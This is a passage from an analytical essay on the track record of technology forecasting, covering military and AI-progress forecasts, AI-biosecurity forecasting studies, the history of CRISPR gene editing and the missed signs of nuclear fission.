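| RAND's experts, 1964 | Mullins | Happened within 30% of the horizon, or in the stated range | 18% |
| Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | Albright | Judges' average was "Okay" or better | 45% |
| Technology, 11 or more years ahead | Fye and colleagues | Happened within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Technology, 10 or more years ahead | Mullins | Happened within 30% of the horizon, or in the stated range | 37% |
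| Ground warfare in 2020 | Kott and Perconti | Ready by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that a robotic scout vehicle would exist in 2020. The horizon is 25 years, and 30% of that is seven and a half, so under the rule of Fye and colleagues the vehicle has to appear between the middle of 2012 and the middle of 2027. If it appears in 2005, the forecast fails by that rule but succeeds by Kott and Perconti's, since the vehicle exists by 2020. If it appears in 2025, the forecast succeeds by Fye's rule and fails by Kott and Perconti's. A set of forecasts in which most technologies arrived well ahead of schedule could therefore score very low by Fye's rule and very high by Kott and Perconti's.

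Kott and Perconti were lenient in other ways too. They counted a technology as ready if any country had tested a complete system, put one on sale or used one experimentally, even if no army had adopted it. This was reasonable because armies often wait for a war before buying something new, and a technology forecaster should not have to predict wars. But some of the forecasts were very easy. One, from a book published in 2000, was that a drone would carry a laser for marking targets, though the US Air Force had already fitted one to a Predator drone in 1999. Other forecasts nearly contradicted each other. One was that an electromagnetic gun would operate on an aircraft, and another was that no such guns would be available on the ground or in the air. Pairs like this push the average toward 0.5 whatever happens.

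Neither rule is quite what a defender needs. Under Kott and Perconti's rule, a weapon predicted for 2020 that appears in 2005 counts as a success, although anyone who relied on the date would have been 15 years late. Under the 30% rule it counts as a failure, although the forecast correctly named the weapon. A more useful score would separately record whether the weapon came and how early or late it was. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Mullins's data did not show the same pattern, since about two-thirds of the trend forecasts eventually came true but only a third of the experts' did. Nearly all those experts came from one survey in 1964, so it remains unclear which approach better predicts whether something will happen.

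It is also unclear how quickly accuracy declines as the horizon lengthens. Mullins found success rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. Because the 30% rule allows an error of three years at a ten-year horizon and nine years at a thirty-year horizon, the success rate would stay constant even if forecasters' errors grew in proportion to the horizon. In the data of Fye and colleagues, errors grew faster than that.

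### Why computing was easier to forecast

Several of these studies found that forecasts about information technology were more accurate than others. Albright found that about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Kott and Perconti's average scores were 0.87 for forecasts about technologies that gather, process or disrupt information and 0.65 for those with mainly physical effects. Forecasts about sensors scored 0.95, while those about weapons fired at a visible target scored 0.50. Fye and colleagues also found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate, but could not explain why from their data.

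Albright's explanation is that computing had a steady trend that forecasters could already see in 1967. Two years earlier, the engineer Gordon Moore had pointed out that the number of components on a chip was doubling regularly. Doubling every two years would mean growth of about 90,000-fold in the 33 years from 1967 to 2000. A forecaster who trusted the trend needed only to ask what people would do with computers thousands of times cheaper. Even an error of a factor of ten would put the predicted date off by no more than seven years. Cheaper computers also helped engineers design better ones, which kept the trend going.

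Physical weapons had no such trend behind them. Today's military explosives release less than twice as much energy per kilogram as TNT, which was first made in 1863. A laser that can shoot down an aircraft needs a lot of power and a way to get rid of heat, and faster chips provide neither. One forecast for 2020 was a propellant much lighter and less bulky than those of the 1990s. That would have required a particular breakthrough in chemistry, whereas forecasts of better sensors assumed only that existing progress would continue.

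A single trend can also make a forecaster look more skilled than they are. Precision-guided mortar rounds, drone-mounted sensors and battlefield networks all depend on small, cheap electronics. Someone who predicted in 1995 that electronics would keep improving would have got dozens of forecasts right, and if chips had stopped improving in 2000, most of those forecasts would have failed together. Kott and Perconti treated their 38 informational forecasts as independent when they calculated that the difference was statistically significant. The difference is probably real, but it rests on far fewer than 38 independent successes.

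Defenders can rely more on forecasts where a technology follows a steady trend. They should be able to see dangers that depend on cheap computing some way ahead, because the trend shows roughly when people will be able to afford the computing required. The record gives them much less reason to rely on forecasts of weapons that require a new physical effect or a new chemical.

### What Muehlhauser could not learn

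Muehlhauser reviewed all of these studies, and commissioned Mullins's himself, because Open Philanthropy wanted to know how far to trust forecasts when giving away money. He concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from the studies.

The accuracy of forecasts is hard to measure, partly because some are vaguely worded. A 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to check (the actual figure was about 6.1 billion). The RAND panel's forecast of "wide access" to a central data store is much harder to judge, because it could mean access for thousands of people or for billions, and a computer network reaches those two levels decades apart. Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check. Another forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000, but people disagree about where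 a city ends, and the sources that Mullins's team found had no figures for that exact year. The team could check only 435 of its 761 usable forecasts, and nobody knows whether the other 43% were more or less accurate.

Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so if half of someone's predictions came true, we can't tell whether they judged their own knowledge well, giving each a 50% chance, or were badly overconfident, giving each 90%. There is also usually nothing to compare the results with. Kott and Perconti cite, as roughly consistent with their own result, a 1981 exercise about mental health care that proved 72% right after 30 years. But that exercise made 18 yes-or-no predictions, of which 13 were correct, and coin tosses would do at least that well about 5% of the time. A 1967 poll of what educated people expected by 2000 would show how much Kahn and Wiener added to common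 knowledge, but Muehlhauser knew of no such poll.

He also objected that the forecasters had little reason to care about being right, since as far as he could tell, nobody connected with the best-known exercises ever went back to check them. Different groups used different methods on different questions, so it is impossible to tell whether the choice of method affected accuracy. Finally, he argued that a grantmaker today might do better than Kahn did, because they know about these past failures and may have practiced assigning probabilities.

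I think these objections tell more heavily against precise comparisons than against rough conclusions.

They make it unwise to quote 37% or 76% as the accuracy of technology forecasting in general, but none of them gives reason to believe that Kahn and Wiener were really 90% right or that their success with computers was an accident.

### The inventions that nobody forecast

All the scores so far measure precision rather than recall, the share of actual inventions that somebody had forecast. Recall matters more to someone guarding against surprise. Kott and Perconti did not count missed technologies, which they call a more profound limitation of their study than the vagueness of the forecasts, and one common in the field. They write that missing a technology is just as serious as wrongly predicting one, because a country that fails to anticipate a critical weapon may face a "catastrophic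 surprise".

They also left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, along with anything too sensitive to assess from public information. That was reasonable for a study of ground warfare that relied on open sources, but it means the most encouraging score in the literature does not cover the weapons that could do the most harm.

Ogburn argued in 1922 that nobody can know inventions in advance, but he later chaired a US government committee that tried to anticipate their effects. Its 1937 report, *Technological Trends and National Policy*, picked out 13 inventions likely to change society, including television, plastics, synthetic rubber, air conditioning and the mechanical cotton picker. Nearly all of them already existed in some form, so the committee was mostly predicting their spread, and most did spread. Critics usually point to technologies it missed, such as nuclear energy, antibiotics,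 jet aircraft and the electronic computer.

The list is damaging, but it can't be used to calculate recall, because the critics compiled it by looking for failures. Some misses were also more avoidable than others. Alexander Fleming had published his discovery of penicillin in 1929, so a committee that read the medical journals could have named it, but chemists in Berlin did not split the uranium nucleus until December 1938, after the report appeared. A proper measurement would count how many of the important inventions of, say, 1937 to 1962 the committee had mentioned, using a list drawn up by people who had not seen the report.

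Japan's Delphi surveys are better suited to checking whether forecasters anticipated important technologies. Every few years since 1971, the Japanese government has asked large numbers of experts when hundreds of possible developments will happen. Researchers can calculate the share of those developments that occurred, but a historian could also list the important technologies of 2000 and look for them among the topics of the 1971 survey. Organizations that look for upcoming medical treatments could do the same over a shorter period by comparing their warnings with the treatments that hospitals later adopted.

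Kott and Perconti's data give a rough indication of recall. Their five sources contributed 95 statements, which shrank to 81 when they merged similar ones. At least 67 of the 81 must have come from only one source, and the longest list had 33 statements, or 41% of the 81. By Good's formula, the chance that another statement would be new is 67 ÷ 95, so about 70% of a sixth source's statements would probably have been new.

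The formula assumes all the authors drew their ideas from the same pool, which is doubtful because one of them was writing a novel. It also counts ideas, some of them wrong, rather than technologies that appeared. But it suggests that no single author came close to listing everything informed people could think of, let alone everything that would happen. Combining many lists should raise recall considerably but lower precision somewhat.

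### Tournaments on AI progress

Forecasting tournaments avoid many of the problems that Muehlhauser described. The organizers write precise questions, participants give probabilities, and someone checks the answers. AI systems now take part too. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best AI systems, but by a margin too small to be statistically significant. Tournaments don't measure recall, however, because participants can't forecast an invention that the organizers didn't think to ask about.

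In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reviews the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be settled. Participants badly underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three on other tests of AI, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

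The same people expected too much of climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the two groups' median forecasts were $4.50 and $3.50 respectively. Kahn and Wiener had also expected too much of physical engineering. Computing was easy to predict in 1967 only in the sense that forecasters knew what was coming, and the 2022 forecasters misjudged how soon advances in computing would arrive.

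Overall, individual participants did no better than two simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. This is partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat extending the trend. Such simple methods do well on ordinary questions but cannot anticipate something unprecedented, which has no trend to extend.

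Forecasters did much better over a single year. In a survey that asked how capable AI would be at the end of 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that most of the other forecasts were close too. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where AI scored 20 percentage points higher than expected. One miss among a handful of tests is weak evidence, but Cybench was the test most directly connected with a dangerous use. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that the same forecasters underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

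Longer forecasts went wrong quickly. At the end of 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert on a panel recruited by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. OpenAI published its agents' proof for Navier–Stokes, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in September 2026.

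An event in 2026 is consistent with the panel's 60% chance by 2040, and the panel was much closer than the researchers surveyed a year earlier. But if the experts had spread that 60% evenly over the 15 years, they would have given each year only about 4%, and someone relying on their forecast would have planned for the 2030s.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored the forecasts of several groups, including this panel, of which Todd was a member. Most people expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. It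 was reasonable to discount what these leaders said because they have an interest in promoting their products, but doing so made forecasts worse.

Todd gives two main reasons for predicting progress that was too slow. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often forecast a rate between the old one and the new one. Todd also misjudged how scores rise. When progress is steady, going from 2% to 4% on a hard test is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one much sooner than expected. Both are mistakes in extending a trend, and Todd made better forecasts after correcting them. Forecasters did correctly predict that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

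### Tests of virology and work in the laboratory

Forecasts about AI and biological weapons have been wrong in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Most participants thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments until after 2030. Researchers found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched such a team when they tested it in April 2025, within months of the survey.

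That error mattered because the experts thought a human-caused epidemic would be much more likely once AI passed the test. The median expert put the yearly risk of one with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI passed. They expected that to take at least five more years, when AI had already passed.

A second study tested whether AI helped people do laboratory work. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt three tasks involved in making a virus: growing human cells, assembling a piece of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Half could use the internet, and the others could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports what 77 forecasters had expected.

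| Completed all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters' median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time the forecasters expected too much of AI. The virologists, who knew the work best, were the furthest off, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. But the trial was too small to rule out that AI helped somewhat. Each group had about 77 people, and roughly five succeeded without AI and four with it. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and later ones are far more capable.

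Both errors make sense if the forecasters overestimated how closely answering questions about experiments is connected to carrying them out. AI learned to answer the questions years earlier than they expected, but this did not enable novices to do the experiments. Defenders who relied only on test scores would have raised the alarm too soon, but relying only on laboratory trials might give them very little warning if later models do enable novices to do the experiments. After seeing the result, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11% in 2030.

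The forecasts of an epidemic itself are almost impossible to score. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3%, and still 86% if the risk is 1.5%, so a quiet decade would hardly help show which figure was right. Forecasters' accuracy on questions with quicker answers also gives little guidance, because in the 2022 tournament the most accurate forecasters did not hold noticeably different views about long-term risks from the least accurate.

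## Why did CRISPR gene editing surprise people when several teams reached it at once?

By the mid-1990s, biologists who wanted to edit genes knew they needed a reliable way to cut both strands of a cell's DNA at any place they chose. The method they had used since the late 1980s changed only about one cell in a million. As Lander explains in *The Heroes of CRISPR*, a cut at the right place makes an edit there much more likely. While repairing the break, the cell may copy in a sequence the experimenter has supplied, or it may rejoin the ends imperfectly and lose a few letters of DNA, which can disable the gene.

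The first general cutting tools were zinc-finger nucleases, proteins that biologists build to recognize and cut a particular stretch of DNA. By 2005 the company Sangamo had used them to correct a disease-causing mutation in human cells. But they were slow and difficult to make, and some were toxic to cells, presumably because they also cut in the wrong places (Carlson, Fahrenkrug and Hackett, *Targeting DNA With Fingers and TALENs*, 2012). TALENs, which biologists developed after 2009 from the proteins of a bacterium that infects plants, were easier to design, but each new target still required a new protein. Anyone following the field could see that researchers wanted a cheaper tool, but few were looking for one in research on how bacteria resist viruses.

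### From bacterial immunity to a cutting tool

Many bacteria keep fragments of DNA from past viral infections within their own DNA, separated by a short repeated sequence. These repeats give CRISPR its name, which stands for "clustered regularly interspaced short palindromic repeats". The bacterium copies the fragments into RNA, a molecule closely related to DNA, and each copy attaches to a cutting protein as a guide. If the same virus returns, the guide pairs with the matching stretch of viral DNA and the protein cuts it.

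Cas9 is the cutting protein that biologists use most. To edit a gene, they put Cas9 into a cell together with a guide that matches about 20 letters of that gene. To edit a different gene, they change only the guide.

Twenty letters are usually enough to pick out one place in the human genome. DNA has four letters, so there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible sequences of that length, and the two strands of the genome contain only about 6.4 billion places where such a sequence could start. The chance that a random sequence also appears elsewhere is therefore about 0.6%. Cas9 sometimes cuts in the wrong place because real genomes are repetitive and it tolerates some mismatches.

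Japanese researchers noticed the repeats in the gut bacterium *E. coli* in 1987 but saw little significance in them. Francisco Mojica, a graduate student in Alicante, found similar repeats in a salt-loving microbe and spent the next decade trying to explain them. In August 2003 he compared 4,500 of the fragments between the repeats with databases of known DNA. Only 88 resembled anything there, but two-thirds of those matched viruses or other mobile DNA connected with the microbe that carried the fragment. Mojica concluded that the repeats were part of an immune system. Four journals rejected his paper before a fifth published it in February 2005.

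Gilles Vergnaud's group near Paris published the same idea a month later, also after four rejections, and Alexander Bolotin, at France's agricultural research institute, published it in September. The discovery that CRISPR is an immune system was therefore also a multiple discovery. Vergnaud was working for the French defense ministry, eleven years before American intelligence officials called genome editing a threat. The ministry had asked him to develop ways of tracing germs that an enemy might use as weapons, and his group noticed the pattern in samples of plague bacteria.

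Scientists at the food company Danisco, who wanted to protect yogurt cultures from viruses, confirmed the idea by experiment in 2007. A year later Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer at Northwestern University showed that the system attacks DNA. In 2011 Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jörg Vogel and their colleagues reported a second RNA that CRISPR needs to work with Cas9. The same year, Virginijus Šikšnys's group in Vilnius moved a whole CRISPR system into a distantly related bacterium and showed that Cas9 was the only protein the system needed to destroy invading DNA. Biologists now knew all the necessary parts. If that made the tool ripe for invention, it took them about a year to invent it.

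### Seven papers in seven months

| Team | Submitted | Published online | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doudna and Charpentier | June 8, 2012 | June 28, 2012 | Cas9 cuts chosen DNA in a test tube |
| Šikšnys | April 6, 2012; to a second journal May 21 | September 4, 2012 | Cas9 cuts chosen DNA in a test tube |
| Zhang | October 5, 2012 | January 3, 2013 | Editing in human and mouse cells |
| Church | October 26, 2012 | January 3, 2013 | Editing in human cells |
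| Doudna | Late 2012 | Late January 2013 | Cutting in human cells |
| Kim | Late 2012 | January 29, 2013 | Cutting in human cells |
| Joung | Late 2012 | Late January 2013 | Deletions in zebrafish |

The two test-tube papers are the better evidence of a multiple. Šikšnys's group submitted theirs first, but the journal *Cell* rejected it after six days without sending it to reviewers. It appeared later as *Cas9–crRNA ribonucleoprotein complex mediates specific DNA cleavage for adaptive immunity in bacteria* (Gasiunas, Barrangou and colleagues, 2012). By then Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna, a structural biologist at Berkeley, had published *A programmable dual-RNA-guided DNA endonuclease in adaptive bacterial immunity* (2012). Both teams showed that they could direct Cas9 to a site they chose. Doudna and Charpentier also fused the two RNAs into a single guide, which later became widely used,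 so by a strict standard the discoveries differ. But if their team had given up, biologists would still have had the main result about ten weeks later.

The five papers of January 2013 were less independent. Feng Zhang, at the Broad Institute in Massachusetts, started in February 2011 after hearing a talk about CRISPR. By Lander's account, he had seen a weak effect in human cells by that April, more than a year before either test-tube paper. George Church of Harvard knew of Zhang's efforts, and Doudna and Charpentier's paper spurred him on. Church then helped Doudna with her experiment and gave Keith Joung the guide design that Joung used in zebrafish. These researchers were competing while reading one another's work and helping one another, but the five papers are still good evidence that none of the researchers was indispensable.

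Lander was president of the Broad Institute, which was fighting Berkeley over the patents, so he is not a neutral historian. Tracy Vence reported in *“Heroes of CRISPR” Disputed* that his essay did not disclose this conflict of interest. He also describes Jin-Soo Kim's cutting as inefficient, although Kim's team reported mutation rates of up to 33% in *Targeted genome engineering in human cells with the Cas9 RNA-guided endonuclease* (2013). Journals record when they receive and publish papers, so the dates in the table don't depend on Lander's judgment. Zhang's early start is harder for outsiders to check.

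### How far and how fast it spread

CRISPR spread largely through Addgene, a nonprofit that stores plasmids and mails copies to laboratories. Plasmids are small rings of DNA that can carry the instructions a cell needs to make Cas9 or a guide. Alyssa Shepard of Addgene writes in *CRISPR Deposits, Distributions, and Other Stats* that Addgene's CRISPR collection began in 2012 with 28 plasmids from the laboratories of Doudna, Zhang and Church. Rachel Leeson reports in *Twenty Years of Addgene Sharing* that it held 197 in 2013 and 17,560 a decade later.

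By June 2018 Addgene had sent more than 100,000 CRISPR plasmids to 3,400 laboratories (*Addgene keeps flow of CRISPR plasmids fast and affordable*, 2018). Total requests had reached 326,557 by the end of 2025, with 48% from the United States and 10% from China. Shepard notes that the number of requests per year has stopped growing.

Neil Thompson and Samantha Zyontz used orders from Addgene to see who had tried CRISPR, then compared them with scientific papers. Only a small share of those who experimented with CRISPR published results. Researchers near Berkeley or Boston were more successful, probably because they could learn in person what written instructions leave out.

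Even so, CRISPR was much easier to use than the earlier tools. David Segal wrote in *Genome Engineering* (2013) that a typical TALEN needs two new protein-coding stretches of DNA for each target, whereas CRISPR needs only a new guide. The Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Gene Editing* (2017) likewise attributed its wide adoption to simplicity and low cost. But CRISPR mostly made cutting the DNA easier and cheaper. Researchers who wanted to be sure they had changed nothing else might still have to sequence whole genomes, which could cost thousands of dollars.

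In November 2018, less than six years after the first papers on CRISPR editing in human cells, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. *Governing biotechnology to provide safety and security* uses the case as an example of why ethical oversight matters. The announcement shocked scientists, although they had foreseen this use of the technology without knowing who would attempt it or when. Doudna had drawn public attention to the prospect of heritable editing, and an international summit had debated it in December 2015.

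### What a careful observer could have named

In 2005 an observer could have named the goal and the zinc-finger tools that already partly met it. To predict CRISPR as well, the observer would have had to see a future tool in three obscure papers on bacterial immunity. There was one good reason to look there: restriction enzymes, the cutting proteins that made genetic engineering possible in the 1970s, also came from research on how bacteria resist viruses. Someone who remembered this could have listed every bacterial defense as a possible source of the next tool. CRISPR would not have stood out on that list, because Bolotin had suggested that it silenced a virus's genes, and nobody had yet shown that it cut DNA.

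The route to gene editing became much easier to identify in 2008, when Marraffini and Sontheimer wrote that the ability to destroy chosen DNA could have "considerable functional utility", especially if it worked outside bacteria and similar microbes. They also applied for a patent that covered editing in eukaryotic cells, but they had too little experimental evidence and eventually abandoned the application. Someone relying on news reports would have missed the idea. Occupational Health & Safety's *Northwestern Researchers' Method May Tame Resistant Bacteria* (2008) presented the discovery as a possible answer to antibiotic resistance, which was also the main application in the scientists' own summary.

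By 2010 the patent application was public, so an observer could have found the prediction, but it was hard to judge how seriously to take it. In *CRISPR interference* (2010), a review of the field, Marraffini and Sontheimer described more than 40 families of CRISPR-associated genes and wrote that the mechanism that blocks invaders was still unknown. Nobody had shown that one protein could do the cutting alone. TALENs had just become possible and had an obvious design. A sensible forecaster would have expected TALENs to become the standard tool and given CRISPR a small chance.

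After June 2012, any biologist could read the prediction in the summary of Doudna and Charpentier's paper. Yet Lander writes that experts still doubted in September that CRISPR would edit human genes well. Their reasons were that mammalian genomes are about 1,000 times larger than those of microbes, that the DNA is packed with proteins inside a nucleus, which bacteria don't have, and that another simple microbial system had already failed to transfer to mammalian cells. But by the middle of that year, Zhang had a reliable version working in human and mouse cells and had not yet published it. Part of the experts' surprise therefore came from unpublished progress, as it often does with military technology.

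No horizon scan or general technology forecast from before 2012 appears to have named CRISPR as a way to edit genes, though this is hard to confirm because governments keep some of their scans private. Broader warnings go back much further. In 1986 Douglas Feith, a US defense official, told a House committee that advances in biotechnology meant new and better biological weapons for any country willing to violate the norm against them. Feith described a kind of danger but gave no date and no mechanism for a defender to watch for.

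CRISPR also surprised some people more than others. *Responsible Learning About Risks Arising from Emerging Biotechnologies* describes the scientific community as "astounded" in 2012, but most scientists had probably not heard of CRISPR then, and Google searches for it took off only in early 2013. The teams that reached it at about the same time had been reading the same small literature for years. They could succeed almost simultaneously and still surprise everyone else, because a multiple discovery needs only a few well-informed people.

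The goal surprised nobody who worked on gene editing. The mechanism was a surprise, and before 2008 only a lucky guess could have identified it. The speed and breadth of CRISPR's adoption also surprised many people, but they were more predictable than the mechanism once the test-tube results were out. An observer in the summer of 2012 knew that thousands of laboratories wanted to edit genes and that a new CRISPR target required only a new guide. Addgene was also already distributing the older editing tools, as Caroline LaManna of Addgene has described. The observer could have predicted that if Cas9 worked in human cells, laboratories everywhere would soon be using it. That forecast would have come about six months before the first papers on human cells and several years before wide use.

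### The 2016 threat assessment

On February 9, 2016, James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, listed genome editing under weapons of mass destruction and proliferation in *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community* (2016). The Genetic Literacy Project's *US Government warns gene editing could be used as weapon of mass destruction* (2016) noted that his list also included a North Korean nuclear detonation and Syria's undeclared chemical weapons. Clapper argued, and ODNI's *Biological Warfare* repeats, that the technology was cheap, widely distributed and developing quickly. He thought research in countries with different regulatory or ethical standards from the West's probably increased the risk of harmful biological products.

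Antonio Regalado opened *Top U.S. Intelligence Official Calls Gene Editing a WMD Threat* (2016) by declaring genome editing a weapon of mass destruction, which went further than James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, had. Clapper's assessment warned of deliberate or accidental misuse but did not identify a weapon or anyone building one. It came three years after the papers on human cells, so it was more a reaction to CRISPR's spread than a forecast of it. Other security officials were only starting to pay attention. According to a National Defense University workshop paper (2016) from that April, scientists were vigorously discussing safety and ethics but had given less thought to security.

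Experts disagreed about whether the alarm was justified. The commentary republished that week by the Genetic Literacy Project argued that Clapper had a point. DiEuliis and Giordano (2017), in *Gene editing using CRISPR/Cas9*, wrote that CRISPR posed no threat in itself, but added that any tool that gives people great power carries at least some risk of misuse. That is true, but it applies equally to many tools that nobody lists alongside nuclear weapons.

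Skeptics argued that editing a microbe is only one step toward a weapon, and that CRISPR does little to help produce, preserve or spread it. Changing one trait can also spoil another. Soviet scientists used older methods to make the bacterium that causes tularemia resistant to many antibiotics, but the altered strains caused less severe disease. By 2018 some senior US intelligence analysts also doubted that CRISPR posed a near-term weapons threat, particularly from non-state groups.

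The skeptics seem to have had the better case about the near term. No attack with a gene-edited organism has come to light in the decade since, although that is weak evidence about the risk of such a rare event. Clapper was right about how widely the technology had spread, and the skeptics' argument depends on the other steps staying difficult. *80 questions for UK biological security* (2021) still treated the use of CRISPR to modify pathogens as an open concern.

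Defenders can do little with a general warning about genome editing, but gene drives gave them a clearer problem. Gene drives are engineered genes that spread through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance would allow, and CRISPR made them much easier to build. They might eliminate malaria-carrying mosquitoes, but they might also damage ecosystems. In 2017 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced $65 million for a program called Safe Genes. According to *CRISPR-Cas and Its Wide-Ranging Applications*, the program's aims included limiting where and for how long gene editors act, blocking unwanted editing and removing engineered genes from the wild. DARPA could set those aims because researchers had already identified the capability and its mechanism.

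## How have dangerous uses emerged from research that was not looking for them?

The biologists who turned CRISPR into an editing tool wanted to edit genes, but the physicists who bombarded uranium in the 1930s were not trying to split it, and the Australian scientists who made mousepox deadlier were looking for a way to stop mice from breeding. Someone who knew only the goals of the uranium and mousepox research would have had little reason to worry about either.

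### Thirty years of atomic speculation

By 1903 scientists knew that radioactive atoms hold far more energy than any fuel. That year the chemist Frederick Soddy called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that perhaps lacked only a detonator. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914. In 1922 the Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote that people would inevitably control atomic energy, perhaps soon and perhaps in a century. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane expected people to reach the moon before that happened. In *Nuclear Fission*, Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) collected four decades of such remarks, many of them by past or future Nobel laureates. The possibility was therefore familiar, but nobody had a workable mechanism, and guesses about the date were not much use.

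In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, said that anyone who claimed to be able to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine. *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), a short report in the Otago Daily Times, left out that condition and told readers that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine.

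With the condition, Rutherford was right. Physicists could split lithium by firing protons at it, and each success released about 17 million electron volts, but only about one proton in 100 million succeeded. If each proton carried one million electron volts, then:

- energy supplied per success = 100 million × 1 million electron volts
- energy released per success = 17 million electron volts

The experimenters put in about six million times as much energy as they got out. This was a good reason to give up on protons as an energy source, but it was not evidence about undiscovered processes. Rutherford seems to have understood this. Around 1930 he told a senior British defense official that nuclear experiments might someday matter to the country's defense, and in 1936 he said that neutrons opened up new possibilities if someone could produce them with little energy.

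Rutherford's remark annoyed Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany. Neutrons have no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel them. Szilard realized that if some element released two neutrons for each one it absorbed, the reaction could sustain itself. One neutron would lead to two, then four, then eight, and after about 80 doublings there would be as many neutrons as there are atoms in a kilogram of uranium. He began applying for patents in 1934 and assigned the one on chain reactions to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

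Szilard came closer than anyone else to predicting the bomb, but he did not know which element would work. He hoped it would be beryllium, and later indium, but neither worked. In the last days of 1938 he gave up and wrote to the Admiralty, asking it to withdraw the patent. A month later, after reading about an experiment in Berlin, he cabled the Admiralty to disregard his letter.

A government that believed Szilard in 1934 could not have known to watch uranium. It could have paid someone to test every element with neutrons. Szilard wanted to do this but found no British physicists who were interested. A group in Rome was already testing the elements this way for a different reason.

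### The missed signs of fission

Enrico Fermi's group in Rome hoped to make elements heavier than uranium, the heaviest then known. When they fired neutrons at lighter elements, a nucleus often absorbed one and turned into the next heavier element. Uranium gave a confusing mixture of radioactive products. Fermi concluded in 1934 that some were new elements, but he had been splitting uranium nuclei without knowing it.

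Pearson (2015), in *On the belated discovery of fission*, describes several occasions when somebody nearly noticed:

- In 1934 the German chemist Ida Noddack pointed out that Fermi had not ruled out uranium breaking into large pieces. Fermi knew of her suggestion but did not pursue it.
- Fermi's group wrapped a uranium sample in foil to block unwanted radiation. The foil also stopped the fragments they would otherwise have detected. Other groups apparently did record the fragments but blamed their electronics.
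- In 1936 Fritz Strassmann, a chemist in Berlin, reported signs of barium, an element not much more than half as heavy as uranium. His colleague Lise Meitner told him to throw the results away.
- In 1938 Irène Joliot-Curie and Pavel Savić in Paris found a product that behaved like lanthanum, another element of middling weight. It was lanthanum, but they assumed it had to be something heavier.

Before fission was discovered, physicists believed that neutrons could not knock anything larger than an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) out of an atom. Nobody had seen an exception, and the accepted theory implied that uranium was 10⁴⁵³ times less likely to split in half than to eject an alpha particle. Yet they could already have calculated from existing measurements that splitting a uranium nucleus would release about 200 million electron volts, along with some neutrons.

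Two of Fermi's collaborators later suggested that somebody could have discovered fission as early as 1935. If so, the lag was short, at less than four years. But expert opinion in those years would have misled an observer. In 1936 Niels Bohr, one of the most respected physicists alive, said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the practical use of their energy seemed.

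Noddack's suggestion is some evidence that fission was predictable, but she was pointing out a gap in Fermi's argument and had no explanation of how a nucleus could break up. She and her husband had also mistakenly claimed to have discovered another element, which may have made Fermi's group distrust her. A list of every unrefuted suggestion in chemistry would have included fission, but probably among hundreds of ideas that led nowhere.

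### From barium to the war offices

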